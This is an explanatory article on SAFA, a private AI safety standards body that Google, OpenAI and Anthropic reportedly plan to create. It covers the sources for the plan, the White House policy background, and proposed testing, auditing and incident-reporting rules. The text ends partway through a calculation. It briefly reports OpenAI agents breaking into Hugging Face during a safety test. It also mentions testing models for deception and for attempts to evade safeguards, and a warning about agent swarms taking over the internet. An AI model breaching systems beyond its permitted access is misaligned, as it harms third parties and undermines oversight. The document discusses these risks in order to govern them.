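# The Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic

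## What is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and how much is known about it?

The Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) is the tentative name of an industry body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly plan to create. It would set common safety rules for companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The rules would cover how to test a system before users get access to it, how to report a safety failure, and who counts as a qualified outside auditor. No government agency would oversee SAFA. Most public knowledge of the plan comes from one article, *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, which the technology news outlet The Information published on 24 September 2026, citing unnamed people "familiar with the matter". The companies then hoped to launch SAFA by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. News searches up to early December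 2026 found no sign of a launch.

### The companies, frontier models and self-regulation

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic develop large AI models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text and other data. These models can answer questions, write software and, increasingly, carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. OpenAI, run by Sam Altman, makes ChatGPT. Anthropic, run by Dario Amodei, makes a family of models called Claude. Google makes Gemini through Google DeepMind, which is run by Demis Hassabis and is a unit of Google's parent company, Alphabet. The three firms compete for customers and researchers, so a joint rule-making body is an unusual step for them.

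A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of capability that exists, and a frontier lab is a company that develops such models. Which models qualify changes as new ones are released. In 2023 the same three companies and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. According to Campus Technology's *Tech Companies Announce Frontier Model Forum to Address Safe, Responsible AI Development* (2023), they then defined frontier models as ones still in development that will exceed the capabilities of existing models. Read literally, this definition excludes a model once it is finished and on sale, whereas the first definition includes it until enough better models appear. Neither definition contains a number, and neither makes clear whether it covers the world's tenth-best model or a freely downloadable one that trails the leaders by some months.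 If a body's rules cover only frontier models, the definition determines who has to follow them.

A self-regulatory organisation is a private body that writes and enforces rules for its own industry, often under a government agency. The companies reportedly modelled SAFA on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that regulates brokerage firms in the United States. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), oversees FINRA. SAFA would also be private, but it would have no such agency above it.

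The word "authority" in the name could mislead, because a private association cannot make law or exempt its members from existing laws. Its rules bind a company if the company has agreed to follow them, or if a statute, a contract or an insurer requires it. *AI風險丨谷歌OpenAI和Anthropic傳成立安全標準機構*, a short item in the Hong Kong Economic Journal (信報財經新聞), described SAFA's planned standards as voluntary. If that is right, they would at first resemble AI companies' earlier voluntary commitments, which are public safety promises that no law requires them to make or keep. SAFA could add a single text that several companies share and an outside check on whether each of them follows it.

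### What The Information reported on 24 September

According to the opening of The Information's article, the three companies were "pushing forward" with a new standards body for AI safety, on their own and without government oversight, and hoped to start it by the end of the year or early in 2027. The article's tags include the name Standards Authority for Frontier AI and the abbreviation SAFA, so the name comes from The Information and not from a later retelling. Because The Information sells subscriptions, most readers have learned the finer details from other outlets.

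One of these is the technology site The Next Web. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, credited the original story to the reporters Leo Schwartz and Stephanie Palazzolo and stressed that the name was tentative. According to Stan, a working group had considered several well-known figures for chief executive, and the companies had first wanted a body with federal oversight but turned to a private one after a draft White House order stalled. Stan said The Next Web had not independently verified any of this.

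The longest account is a Chinese-language article by 李 for the financial news site Wallstreetcn, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. According to the article, the preparations had reached the stage of designing SAFA's leadership and functions. The working group was discussing candidates for chief executive, chair and scientific advisers, though nobody had yet approached some of them. It was still debating whether SAFA should test models itself or only support testing by others. It also hadn't settled who could join, or how SAFA would share work with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department unit that already tests frontier models.

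These accounts describe a project with people working on it, a provisional name and a target date, but no settled structure. None identifies the members of the working group or mentions a budget, a legal form or a signed agreement among the three companies. In the original account, the companies were acting "in hopes of" a launch, which is weaker than a decision to launch.

The reporting does not establish that the companies have permanently rejected government oversight. The Hong Kong item describes SAFA as operating without *direct* government supervision, a slightly softer claim than "without government oversight". According to 李, the White House had told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government stepped in any further. On that account, the government has no role in the first version of SAFA but could have one in a later version.

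It is also unclear how SAFA's voluntary standards could bind a company that had never joined. 李 reported that Meta and many developers of open models were not expected to fall within the first round of evaluations, but that the standards might bind them later if their models became capable enough. SAFA itself would set the benchmarks for deciding which models need evaluation. A large customer might demand compliance, or a legislature might write the standards into law, but no source describes such a mechanism, and Stan noted that SAFA's enforcement powers had not been set out. The Wallstreetcn article does present SAFA as having more power to act than the Frontier Model Forum, but this seems to describe what the founders want, since the same article leaves open whether SAFA would run tests at all.

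### How reliable the report is

The retellings agree with one another on the main points, and it would be easy to count them as several confirmations. They are one. Stan, the Wallstreetcn article and the Hong Kong item all go back to the same unnamed people, and their agreement shows that the outlets relayed the story faithfully. It gives no further reason to believe that the people were right. (The tags on the original article offer a small check on the relaying: they include several of the possible leaders whom the Wallstreetcn article lists.)

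Better support appeared in the two weeks before the report. Around 13 September, The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* described talks among the three companies about a standards body. It too relied on people familiar with the matter, and it dated the talks to before 12 September, when Amodei published an essay calling on AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing.

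Two days after that story, on 15 September, OpenAI's global policy chief, Chris Lehane, told a briefing in Washington that OpenAI had been engaged with Anthropic and Google for several weeks, according to a Bloomberg story reprinted in Claims Journal, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). "It's better to try to work together to prioritize safety," Lehane said, and he cited the airline industry as a precedent. His timing means the contacts began before Amodei's essay, which matches the account The Information got from unnamed sources. This is the only part of that account that can be checked against a company's public statement.

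It is reasonable to treat joint work on a standards body as confirmed by OpenAI, although no quoted statement explains what "working on" meant. The confirmation comes from an AFP story published by The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), which attributed to OpenAI the statement that the three companies were working on such a body. AFP paraphrased the statement and quoted no OpenAI official on the point, but this is still a direct attribution to a named company by a major news agency, and it fits both of The Information's stories. AFP traced the idea to Hassabis's July proposal for a self-regulator modelled on FINRA. Lehane's words in the Bloomberg story don't mention a standards body. They concern cooperation on safety, which could be limited to exchanging test results or warning each other of attacks.

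The confirmation came nine days before The Information's main report, so it does not cover the name, the launch date, the leadership search or the decision to go ahead without a government overseer, all of which first appeared in that report. It also came only from OpenAI. Spokespeople for Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not immediately respond to Bloomberg's request for comment. Altman called for national and international standards for frontier AI at the UN Security Council on 23 September, according to Stan, but that did not amount to announcing a body to write them.

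The table sorts the main points by how well the evidence supports them.

| Point | Standing | Source |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI is working with Anthropic and Google on safety | Confirmed on the record by OpenAI, 15 September | Claims Journal |
| The joint work includes a standards body on the lines of FINRA | Attributed to OpenAI, 15 September, without a direct quotation | The Straits Times, from AFP |
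| No government oversight; launch by the end of 2026 or early 2027 | Reported from unnamed sources | The Information |
| The name, still tentative; a working group | Reported from unnamed sources | Stan |
| Standards would be voluntary | Reported from unnamed sources | 信報財經新聞 |
| Who may join | Undecided | 李 |
| Whether SAFA tests models itself | Undecided | 李 |
| Enforcement powers | Not set out | Stan |

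Some of the reported details are more reliable than others. People inside a project generally know whether it exists and what its working title is, but they know less about when it will open. That depends on lawyers, recruitment and agreement among three companies, so a launch date given in September could slip even if sources described the plan accurately. The report that there would be no government overseer falls between these in reliability. It described the plan as of late September, after an earlier version with federal oversight had failed, and this part of the plan could change again.

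### The position in early December 2026

News searches covering October to early December 2026 found no launch, charter, legal entity, new members or change of name for SAFA, and no denial by any of the three companies. The latest article found that mentions SAFA by name is Stan's, of 28 September. These general searches could have missed a company registration or a body that had opened under a different name. A different name is a real possibility because SAFA was only a provisional one.

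It is hard to tell from the silence whether the companies are still pursuing the plan. The reported target runs into early 2027 and has not passed, and founding such a body takes a lot of private work, such as drafting by-laws and taking legal advice. The design reported in September is still the most recent one available, and nobody outside the project can say how much of it the companies have kept.

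On 29 September, shortly after the report, President Donald Trump and AI company leaders agreed a safety accord at the White House. The accord is separate from SAFA, though it can be mistaken for SAFA's launch. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described it as a voluntary agreement between Trump and six firms on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Both the accord and SAFA are voluntary and involve audits, but the accord is an agreement with the President, while SAFA would be an organisation that the companies set up for themselves.

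An AI-generated summary attached to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) also mentions Trump's plan for a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. If created, the board could become the government counterpart that SAFA lacks, or a rival to it. This is speculation, as no source found connects the board or the pact with SAFA.

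## Why did the companies decide to go ahead without the government?

No published account of SAFA quotes Google, OpenAI or Anthropic on why the body would have no government overseer, so the reason can only be inferred from events before and after the draft White House order stalled.

### A voluntary order and two improvised holds

In May 2026 the White House had prepared an executive order inviting AI companies to give the government early access to new models, so that officials could strengthen computer networks before anyone used the models to attack them. The hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials and business leaders, according to *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg story reprinted by Claims Journal. The draft order would have given the government 90 days with a model before its public launch, The Washington Times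 (2026) reported, and companies were said to fear product delays.

PBS reported that Trump called off the signing, planned for 21 May, because he disliked the text. The News International's *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (2026), which retells a Business Insider story, attributes the cancellation to a phone call that morning from David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser. The Washington Times reported that Elon Musk of xAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta also opposed the draft, while OpenAI had supported it. The industry was therefore already split over federal review some weeks before Hassabis published his proposal for a standards body.

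On 2 June Trump signed a milder version, Executive Order 14409, without a ceremony. The order (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026) directed officials to set up classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency would use the results to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". A developer could then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". Those partners would get the model before the public, so the government might see it more than 30 days before its public launch.

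The order also said that nothing in its section on frontier models authorised a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model. This limits only the powers created by that section. Another clause preserves agencies' existing authority under other laws, so the order did not rule out the government holding models back under those laws.

The same month, officials used one of those other laws to impose export controls to keep foreign nationals from using Anthropic's best models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic temporarily disabled both. The company then spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established rules or protocol, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*. OpenAI hoped to avoid the same outcome and agreed to offer GPT-5.6 at first only to partners the government had vetted. It released the model to the public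 in early July, after negotiations and tests with the Commerce Department.

Both companies called the government's moves excessive for the safety problems that officials had identified, according to the Bloomberg story in Claims Journal. They had also learned that an officially optional review could be hard to refuse, and that they could not know in advance how long it would take or what would satisfy the reviewers. A permanent body with published tests would be more predictable, so the companies had commercial as well as safety reasons to want a regulator.

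The government also wanted a more orderly process. *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that officials were negotiating benchmarks and timelines for advanced models. The talks also covered who could use new models, in the United States and abroad.

### What Hassabis proposed

Hassabis published his plan on 14 July, after months of briefing the administration, the heads of rival labs and European officials. He told Axios that the crackdown on Mythos and Fable had been "a bit of a wake-up call".

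In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis called on the United States to establish a standards body modeled on FINRA and under federal oversight. Industry would provide most of the money, because the body would need world-class researchers and enough computing power for large-scale tests. The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. In the Axios interview, he said independent members should hold a majority.

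The body would first choose benchmarks, which are standard tests of what a model can do, to decide which models its rules covered. Any model that reached certain scores would count as "Frontier-class", regardless of its country of origin or whether its developer let others download it. The body would encourage companies with such models, called "Frontier Labs", to publish technical details, vet key staff, keep strong cybersecurity and pay for enough safety research. A start-up or university whose models fell below the scores would be exempt.

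Labs would at first submit their models voluntarily for review up to 30 days before release. Testers would check for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, biology and other high-risk areas, and for signs that a model was deceiving people or trying to get around its safeguards. Federal agencies and the US National Labs would help with national security tests. The labs would help design the first tests, but Hassabis wanted the body to develop its own and keep them secret, because a developer that knows a test can tune its model to pass it. The body would update the tests often, perhaps every three months, and drop any that had become too easy.

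The voluntary stage was meant to be short. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the US. This requirement depended on the government. Hassabis also wanted the body to be able to coordinate the frontier labs to slow development if the danger became serious enough.

He hoped the body would be operating before the end of the year and described the administration's response as very positive. Altman, Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella publicly praised the plan. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called it "excellent", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*.

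Amodei, Clark's chief executive, had asked for something stricter. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he argued that AI was advancing far too fast for political institutions, which he compared to Treebeard, the slow-moving tree creature in *The Lord of the Rings*. He wanted a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates air safety in the United States. The agency would have the power to block model releases from its first day, whereas under Hassabis's plan a lab could refuse review for as long as the voluntary stage lasted.

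The stronger plan, an agency with power to block releases, was harder to start because it would almost certainly need an act of Congress. A voluntary body needs only members and money. This probably helps explain why the project that survived into September came from Hassabis's essay rather than Amodei's.

Altman proposed a third design, an international forum led by the United States and modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. It would certify countries as well as companies, and those that failed to comply could lose access to frontier models and markets. None of the three men proposed in July that the industry should supervise itself alone.

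### The Treasury plan and the stalled order

The administration was already considering a plan much like Hassabis's. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a proposal for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC, according to unnamed people cited in a Bloomberg story that Claims Journal carried on 20 July. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing it, and Trump had not yet seen it. The proposal was meant to satisfy both financial firms worried about AI-assisted hacking and AI companies frustrated by improvised rules, and both industries would have helped set the standards.

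Bloomberg's sources did not make clear which tests the regulator would require, who would pay for it or what the SEC would supervise. The SEC normally regulates securities markets, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was publicly traded at the time.

Competition with China complicated the debate. That same week the Chinese start-up Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model that rivalled more expensive American ones, and AI-related stocks fell. Officials responded by speeding up their work to give the industry clearer rules, but Sacks, who still advised Trump, complained that America was "tying itself in knots", partly by pushing for government approval of models.

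By August the administration had a draft executive order. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* cited two people who had viewed a draft, which called for a self-regulatory organisation for companies that produce state-of-the-art models. Officials had been circulating the draft internally for some weeks, but by 28 August progress had stalled, according to Hess (2026) in *US still pinning down AI approach*.

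Stan says the draft failed to win enough support inside the administration, while 李 says it stalled because Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, publicly opposed it. Both writers were summarising the same article in The Information, and they may have picked out different parts of one explanation, since objections from two such powerful executives could easily have cost the draft support among officials.

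The most detailed evidence on Zuckerberg's role weakens the case that he killed the plan. Trump phoned him during the week of 17 August, according to The News International, whose account originates with a senior White House official. Zuckerberg raised objections but did not ask Trump to drop the plan. He argued that the people appointed to the new body should share Trump's light-touch approach to AI, which would matter only if the body was created. The call may still have contributed to the stall, which was first reported shortly afterwards. The official is the only source for this account and might have wanted to play down a businessman's influence on the President.

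The evidence on Huang is weaker. The Straits Times quoted him calling predictions of AI disaster "irresponsible", but he made those remarks on 14 September, more than two weeks after the reports of the stall. The remarks cannot have caused the stall, although he may have raised objections earlier.

Sacks may have mattered as much as either of them. He wanted a voluntary industry body like the Motion Picture Association, which rates films without direct government enforcement, and he mocked the FINRA model, saying it would leave AI models "lined up in a queue" for approval. He claimed that Musk supported his version, though Musk had praised Hassabis's plan in July. No account blames Sacks for the August stall, but he had reportedly stopped one AI order in May and had made it clear that he disliked this one.

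The White House proposal had stalled but had not been rejected, so the companies faced a delay of unknown length. On 4 September, The News International described the proposal as still alive. Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026), published on 17 September, reported that senior officials had been meeting almost daily in recent months to discuss possible guardrails.

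### The turn to a private body

Meanwhile, pressure to act on safety was growing. A group of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and code. *White House AI Accord Raises Monopoly Fears* (Chen, 2026) dates the break-in to July, and 李 linked it to the urgency behind SAFA. In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives" (The Times of Israel, *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*).

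A few days later, on 12 September, Amodei published his call for a slowdown. He argued that companies should pace the growth of AI's abilities "so that risk prevention has time to keep up" (Isaac, 2026, *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*, New York Times). He also called for independent auditors to check companies against safety standards, and for countries to cooperate on rules. He warned that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed that the pace should be slower.

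The essay gave the companies another reason to want a standards body. A company that slows down alone loses ground to its competitors, so each has an interest in common rules and a way to check that the others follow them. Companies could start work on shared audits without waiting for Congress or the President.

In the message that 李 described, the White House left the three companies to agree on standards first. At the time, Congress was making slow progress ahead of the November midterm elections, and the White House was not pushing for new rules of its own. Trump was dismissing warnings about AI as "hoaxes", The Straits Times reported.

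If that account is right, the lack of a government overseer was partly the government's own choice. The timing is plausible, since the companies' talks began around the time of the stall, according to remarks by Lehane of OpenAI. But the account comes only from unnamed sources, and anyone close to the project would have a motive to say that Washington had asked for the private route.

The table compares the main plans with what the companies reportedly settled on.

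| Plan | Model for it | Government's role | Power to block a release | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's | Federal Aviation Administration | Runs the agency | From the first day | Axios |
| Hassabis's | FINRA | Oversees the body | After a voluntary stage | Hassabis |
| Altman's | International Atomic Energy Agency | Leads an international forum | Indirect, through access to models and markets | Axios |
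| Treasury's | FINRA | Oversees through the SEC | Unclear | Claims Journal |
| Sacks's | Motion Picture Association | No direct enforcement | None; voluntary | The News International |
| SAFA, as reported | FINRA | No oversight | Not set out | Stan |

The companies reportedly modelled SAFA on FINRA, but the result is closer to what Sacks wanted. SAFA would be a voluntary body with no agency above it, much like the film-ratings system he favoured, but with safety tests and auditors. No source reports that the companies were trying to please him. They may just have kept the parts of Hassabis's plan that they could carry out by themselves.

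By going ahead without the government, the companies lost the prospect that every frontier developer would eventually have to pass the tests to sell in the United States. They also lost protection from further improvised holds, which had been a large part of the appeal of a federal regulator. Officials could still use export controls against a model that had passed every SAFA test. At most, SAFA could produce test results that officials trust, so that they have less reason to intervene.

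### The White House accord and what it changed

The White House accord of 29 September came five days after The Information's report on SAFA. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, an Associated Press story (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), confirmed the signatories and the main terms, which Trump posted on his social media site that evening. Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google and Greg Brockman for OpenAI. Zuckerberg, Huang and Musk also signed, for Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which are not among SAFA's reported founders.

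The document is formally called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Each company promises to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and to give its oversight staff enough authority to keep models from hacking into other systems. It also promises to have an independent external auditor check whether these controls work. A committee of the company's board would then read the reports from internal and external auditors. Rugaber and colleagues pointed out that the companies already took some of these measures or had promised them before.

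Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it. House Speaker Mike Johnson described it as a statement of principles and voluntary commitments (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). On the same day, Trump promised that the government would not limit AI development. Amodei told reporters that how to address AI's risks was "still under discussion".

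The accord made a federal overseer for SAFA less likely in the near term. Duball read it as a sign that the United States would stick with self-regulation, while Congress remained at an impasse and Trump continued to oppose federal legislation. Johnson told reporters that the legislative ideas in an earlier House report on AI were out of date and that consensus was hard to find. A private body with no agency above it now fitted federal policy, although in July it would have fallen short of what the administration was considering.

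The accord may also have given SAFA a clearer job. Each signatory has promised to use an external auditor, but neither Duball nor Rugaber and colleagues describe any common standard for who qualifies or what an audit must cover. SAFA would reportedly set such standards. If it did, the signatories could become its first customers, including companies that had no part in founding it. But each company could just as well keep its promise without SAFA by choosing its own auditor on its own terms.

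Trump promised to name someone within days to oversee the agreement, in addition to the planned board of about ten people. As he described them, neither would have legal authority over SAFA like the SEC's over FINRA. The accord leaves open a larger change, stating that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations." A law requiring outside audits would have to define a qualified auditor, and Congress could write its own definition or adopt one the industry had already drawn up.

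## What would SAFA do, and what can its tests show?

SAFA would have four tasks, according to 李: supporting outside tests of models before release, writing rules for how developers report safety and security incidents, turning the labs' earlier voluntary promises into defined practice, and setting qualifications for auditors. Stan lists all of these except the voluntary promises. All four appear in 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), but that article is labelled as AI-generated, so it is weak support. No draft of any SAFA rule is public, so the best guide to what the rules would need is existing testers' practice and published proposals.

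### Supporting tests before release

"Supporting" tests could mean publishing a method, lending computing power or finding testers for a lab that has none. Whether SAFA, CAISI or a private group does the testing, a usable rule has to specify which version of the model the testers get, how much of its workings they can see, how long they have to test it and who reads the results.

A lab usually has several versions of the same model. The version it sells refuses many dangerous requests, and filters block others. If a tester asks that version for help with a biological weapon, it will probably refuse, which doesn't show whether the model has the knowledge. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that a released product's safeguards can hide the model's capabilities. Testers can avoid this problem by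 using a "helpful-only" version, which does not refuse. They still need the finished product to test its safeguards, so a rule that grants access to "the model" is too vague.

Charnock and colleagues sort access to a model's workings into three grades. With black-box access, a tester can send prompts and read the answers, and sometimes the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the internals, such as the probability the model gave to each word it might have written. White-box access gives the tester all of the internals and the ability to retrain the model. Deeper access makes testers less likely to miss a dangerous ability, but makes leaks more damaging. Word probabilities alone can let an outsider work out details of a model's size and design. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of this risk with controlled interfaces and confidentiality agreements.

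Testers often get very little time. Apollo Research, a British group that tests models for deception, and the UK government's AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. A week is enough to run existing tests, but it leaves little time to design new ones for an unfamiliar model or to discover that a low score came from a bug in the testing software.

Test reports also need enough detail for a reader to judge them. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) explains that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots. Agents act through tools, so their results depend heavily on the set-up. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists what an assessment should disclose: the system tested, its tools, the methods for drawing out its abilities, the resources available and the checks on the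 results. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* argues for as much openness as possible by default. According to a summary by the UK AISI, the main exception is material that would help someone misuse a model or spoil the test for later use.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes sending the full audit report to the company's board and senior executives, and in some cases to a regulator. The public would get a summary that the auditor had vouched for. SAFA has no regulator above it, so unless its rules gave it a right to the full report, people outside the company and its testers might never read it.

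### Reporting incidents

According to 李, the OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a safety test. A rule that covered only harm from released products would not have covered the break-in, even though the agents targeted another company's systems. SAFA's definition of an incident would therefore have to include events during testing and use inside the lab.

It would also need a minimum level of severity. Brundage and colleagues propose four kinds of risk for auditors to examine: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, failures of information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. They checked this list against the 300 most recent entries in the public AI Incident Database. It covered all of them except cases that did not involve frontier AI, such as self-driving cars, and cases without very significant harm, such as invented citations in a book.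 So the kinds of risk are fairly easy to define, but it is harder to decide how severe an event must be. Near misses make that decision even harder. In aviation they often give early warning of a disaster, but if a lab had to report every odd action by every agent, the important cases would be hard to find.

No source gives a deadline for SAFA's reports. Any deadline would also need a clear starting point. For example, a lab might notice in March that someone may have copied a model, then confirm in May that the theft took place in January. If the deadline were counted from the theft, it would have passed before the lab suspected anything. Counting from confirmation would give the lab a reason to investigate slowly. SAFA could avoid both problems by requiring a short notice soon after the lab discovers a possible theft and a full account later. Labs would still have to file any reports required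 by law.

Who receives the reports affects how candid they are. If a lab reports a weakness promptly, other labs could fix the same weakness in their own models, but attackers could also exploit it. Brundage and colleagues add that public reports can bring bad press, which gives companies a reason to obscure what happened. Companies would probably be franker in confidential reports to SAFA, but outsiders could not then check whether SAFA had acted on them.

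### Defining the promises and qualifying the auditors

AI companies began publishing voluntary safety policies in September 2023. Sixteen companies promised to do so at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and twelve had published one by March 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. The policies have grown longer. However, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which compares companies' safety practices, found that the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI sometimes still lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear authority for decisions.

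A lab's promise to test each new model for hacking ability and hold back any that is too dangerous would be too vague for an auditor to check. SAFA would have to name the test, the score that counts as too dangerous, the person who can stop the release and the records that an auditor may demand. Companies might resist that much detail, since a vague promise is easier to keep. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found a similar weakness in OpenAI's plan for regulation, which was much less specific about measurement methods, thresholds and the bodies that would do the assessing than about overriding other laws.

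Keeping standards up to date is another difficulty. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) describes international standards as made by consensus and reviewed every few years. Several generations of models can come out between reviews. A private body with three founders could move faster, but its standards would lack the wide agreement that gives international standards much of their authority.

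The auditor qualifications would cover both organisations and individuals, 李 reported. SAFA could draw on best-practice guidance for outside evaluators published by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), whose ten members include the United States, Britain and the European Union. Brundage and colleagues suggest a basic certificate with extra endorsements for specialities such as biosecurity. They would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they audit and make people wait before moving between labs and audit firms.

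Strict rules could leave too few auditors. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety testing of frontier models, with perhaps 15 to 20 at Apollo Research. Many experts own shares in AI companies, which they often can't sell quickly. Brundage and colleagues would let recent lab employees do narrow technical work on an audit without leading it, which is a sensible compromise while the field is this small.

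### Which models the rules would cover

SAFA would reportedly use benchmarks to decide which models its rules cover, as in Hassabis's plan, but a fixed cutoff score goes out of date quickly. Suppose the rules covered models that scored at least 80% on a set of programming problems, when the best model scored 85% and most others about 60%. A year later, ten companies might have models that score above 95%, and testers would call the benchmark saturated. The rules would then cover all ten companies' models. SAFA would need harder problems, not just a higher cutoff, because the small gaps between top scores would reflect luck and faulty questions more than ability.

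A moving threshold avoids part of this problem. Brundage and colleagues count a system as frontier if its general performance is no more than a year behind the best, so the threshold rises as the best models improve. But measuring the best model's performance still requires a benchmark that it hasn't saturated.

A separate problem is that models can be trained on the test. Once a benchmark's questions are public, copies can end up in the next model's training data, and its score then partly measures memory. If the benchmark determines which models the rules cover, they may cover a model whose score overstates its ability. The error is more dangerous in a safety test, because a model may have learned the right answers to familiar questions and still behave badly elsewhere. In July 2026, the US standards agency NIST started a testing programme that uses data kept out of every model's training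 set, according to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026).

Even secret questions become less useful with use, because when outsiders test a model on the developer's own computers, the developer may be able to record every question. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to look at, keep or train on these questions without the auditor's consent, but found that companies often declined to guarantee that they would not train on them. Both this risk and saturation support Hassabis's suggestion of quarterly updates.

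General benchmarks can also miss dangerous models. A system trained mainly on biological data might be dangerous in that field but mediocre at everything else. The UK AISI reports that evaluators at a meeting made a similar point, that scores on public benchmarks do not always measure risk. SAFA could add a separate threshold for each dangerous field, so that it would cover any model that scores high in at least one of them.

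Companies would have some influence over whether they qualified as Frontier Labs, because a model usually scores higher when it gets more computing time per question. Hassabis expects the title to carry "significant prestige", which would tempt companies to seek a high score, but a company that feared delay would prefer a low one. SAFA would need to fix the test settings so that companies couldn't choose their own results.

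### A 30-day review of an imagined model

Suppose a company has finished a new model and wants to start selling it in a month. The table shows how the model would be reviewed, combining what sources have reported about SAFA with Hassabis's proposal. The division into days is invented.

| Day | What happens | Origin of the step |
|---|---|---|
| Before day 1 | The model passes the benchmark score and counts as frontier | Reported for SAFA by 李; also in Hassabis's plan |
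| 1 | The company voluntarily hands the model over for review | Hassabis; no source reports a 30-day period for SAFA |
| 2–4 | Qualified outside testers set up their access | Auditor qualifications reported for SAFA by 李; access terms unknown |
| 5–20 | They test for hacking, biological danger, deception and attempts to get round safeguards | Outside testing reported for SAFA by 李; the list of dangers is Hassabis's |
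| 21–26 | The company repairs faults and the testers check again | Imagined |
| 27–30 | The testers report and the company decides whether to release | Imagined; Stan notes that SAFA's enforcement powers are not set out |
| After release | The company reports incidents and repairs new weaknesses | Incident rules reported for SAFA by 李; repairs from Hassabis |

Thirty days would be generous by current standards. That is 21 or 22 business days, just enough for the longest category of assessment that Charnock and colleagues describe, which is more than 20 business days. But Hassabis wrote "up to" 30 days, so a lab could offer less.

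Repairing a model during the review can make earlier test results out of date. If the company retrains the model on day 22 to remove a fault, the results from the previous two weeks come from a version it will never release. Retraining can also change behaviour unrelated to the fault. The testers could repeat every test and miss the release date, or repeat a sample and accept some risk. SAFA would need a rule for how large a change must be to restart the review, and Brundage and colleagues say the field has not agreed on one.

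If the testers find something serious on day 29, nothing in SAFA as reported clearly stops the company from releasing the model on day 30. Under Hassabis's compulsory stage, that finding would keep the model off the US market.

### How many runs it takes to find a rare failure

Even a skilled tester working with a cooperative company can miss harmful behavior if it is rare. Suppose a model does something harmful in 1 of every 1,000 runs, where a run is one complete attempt at a task. The chance that a single run is harmless is 0.999. If the runs are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the odds for the others, the chance that all *n* runs are harmless is 0.999ⁿ.

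A tester who wants a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once needs the chance of missing it to fall to 5%:

0.999ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2

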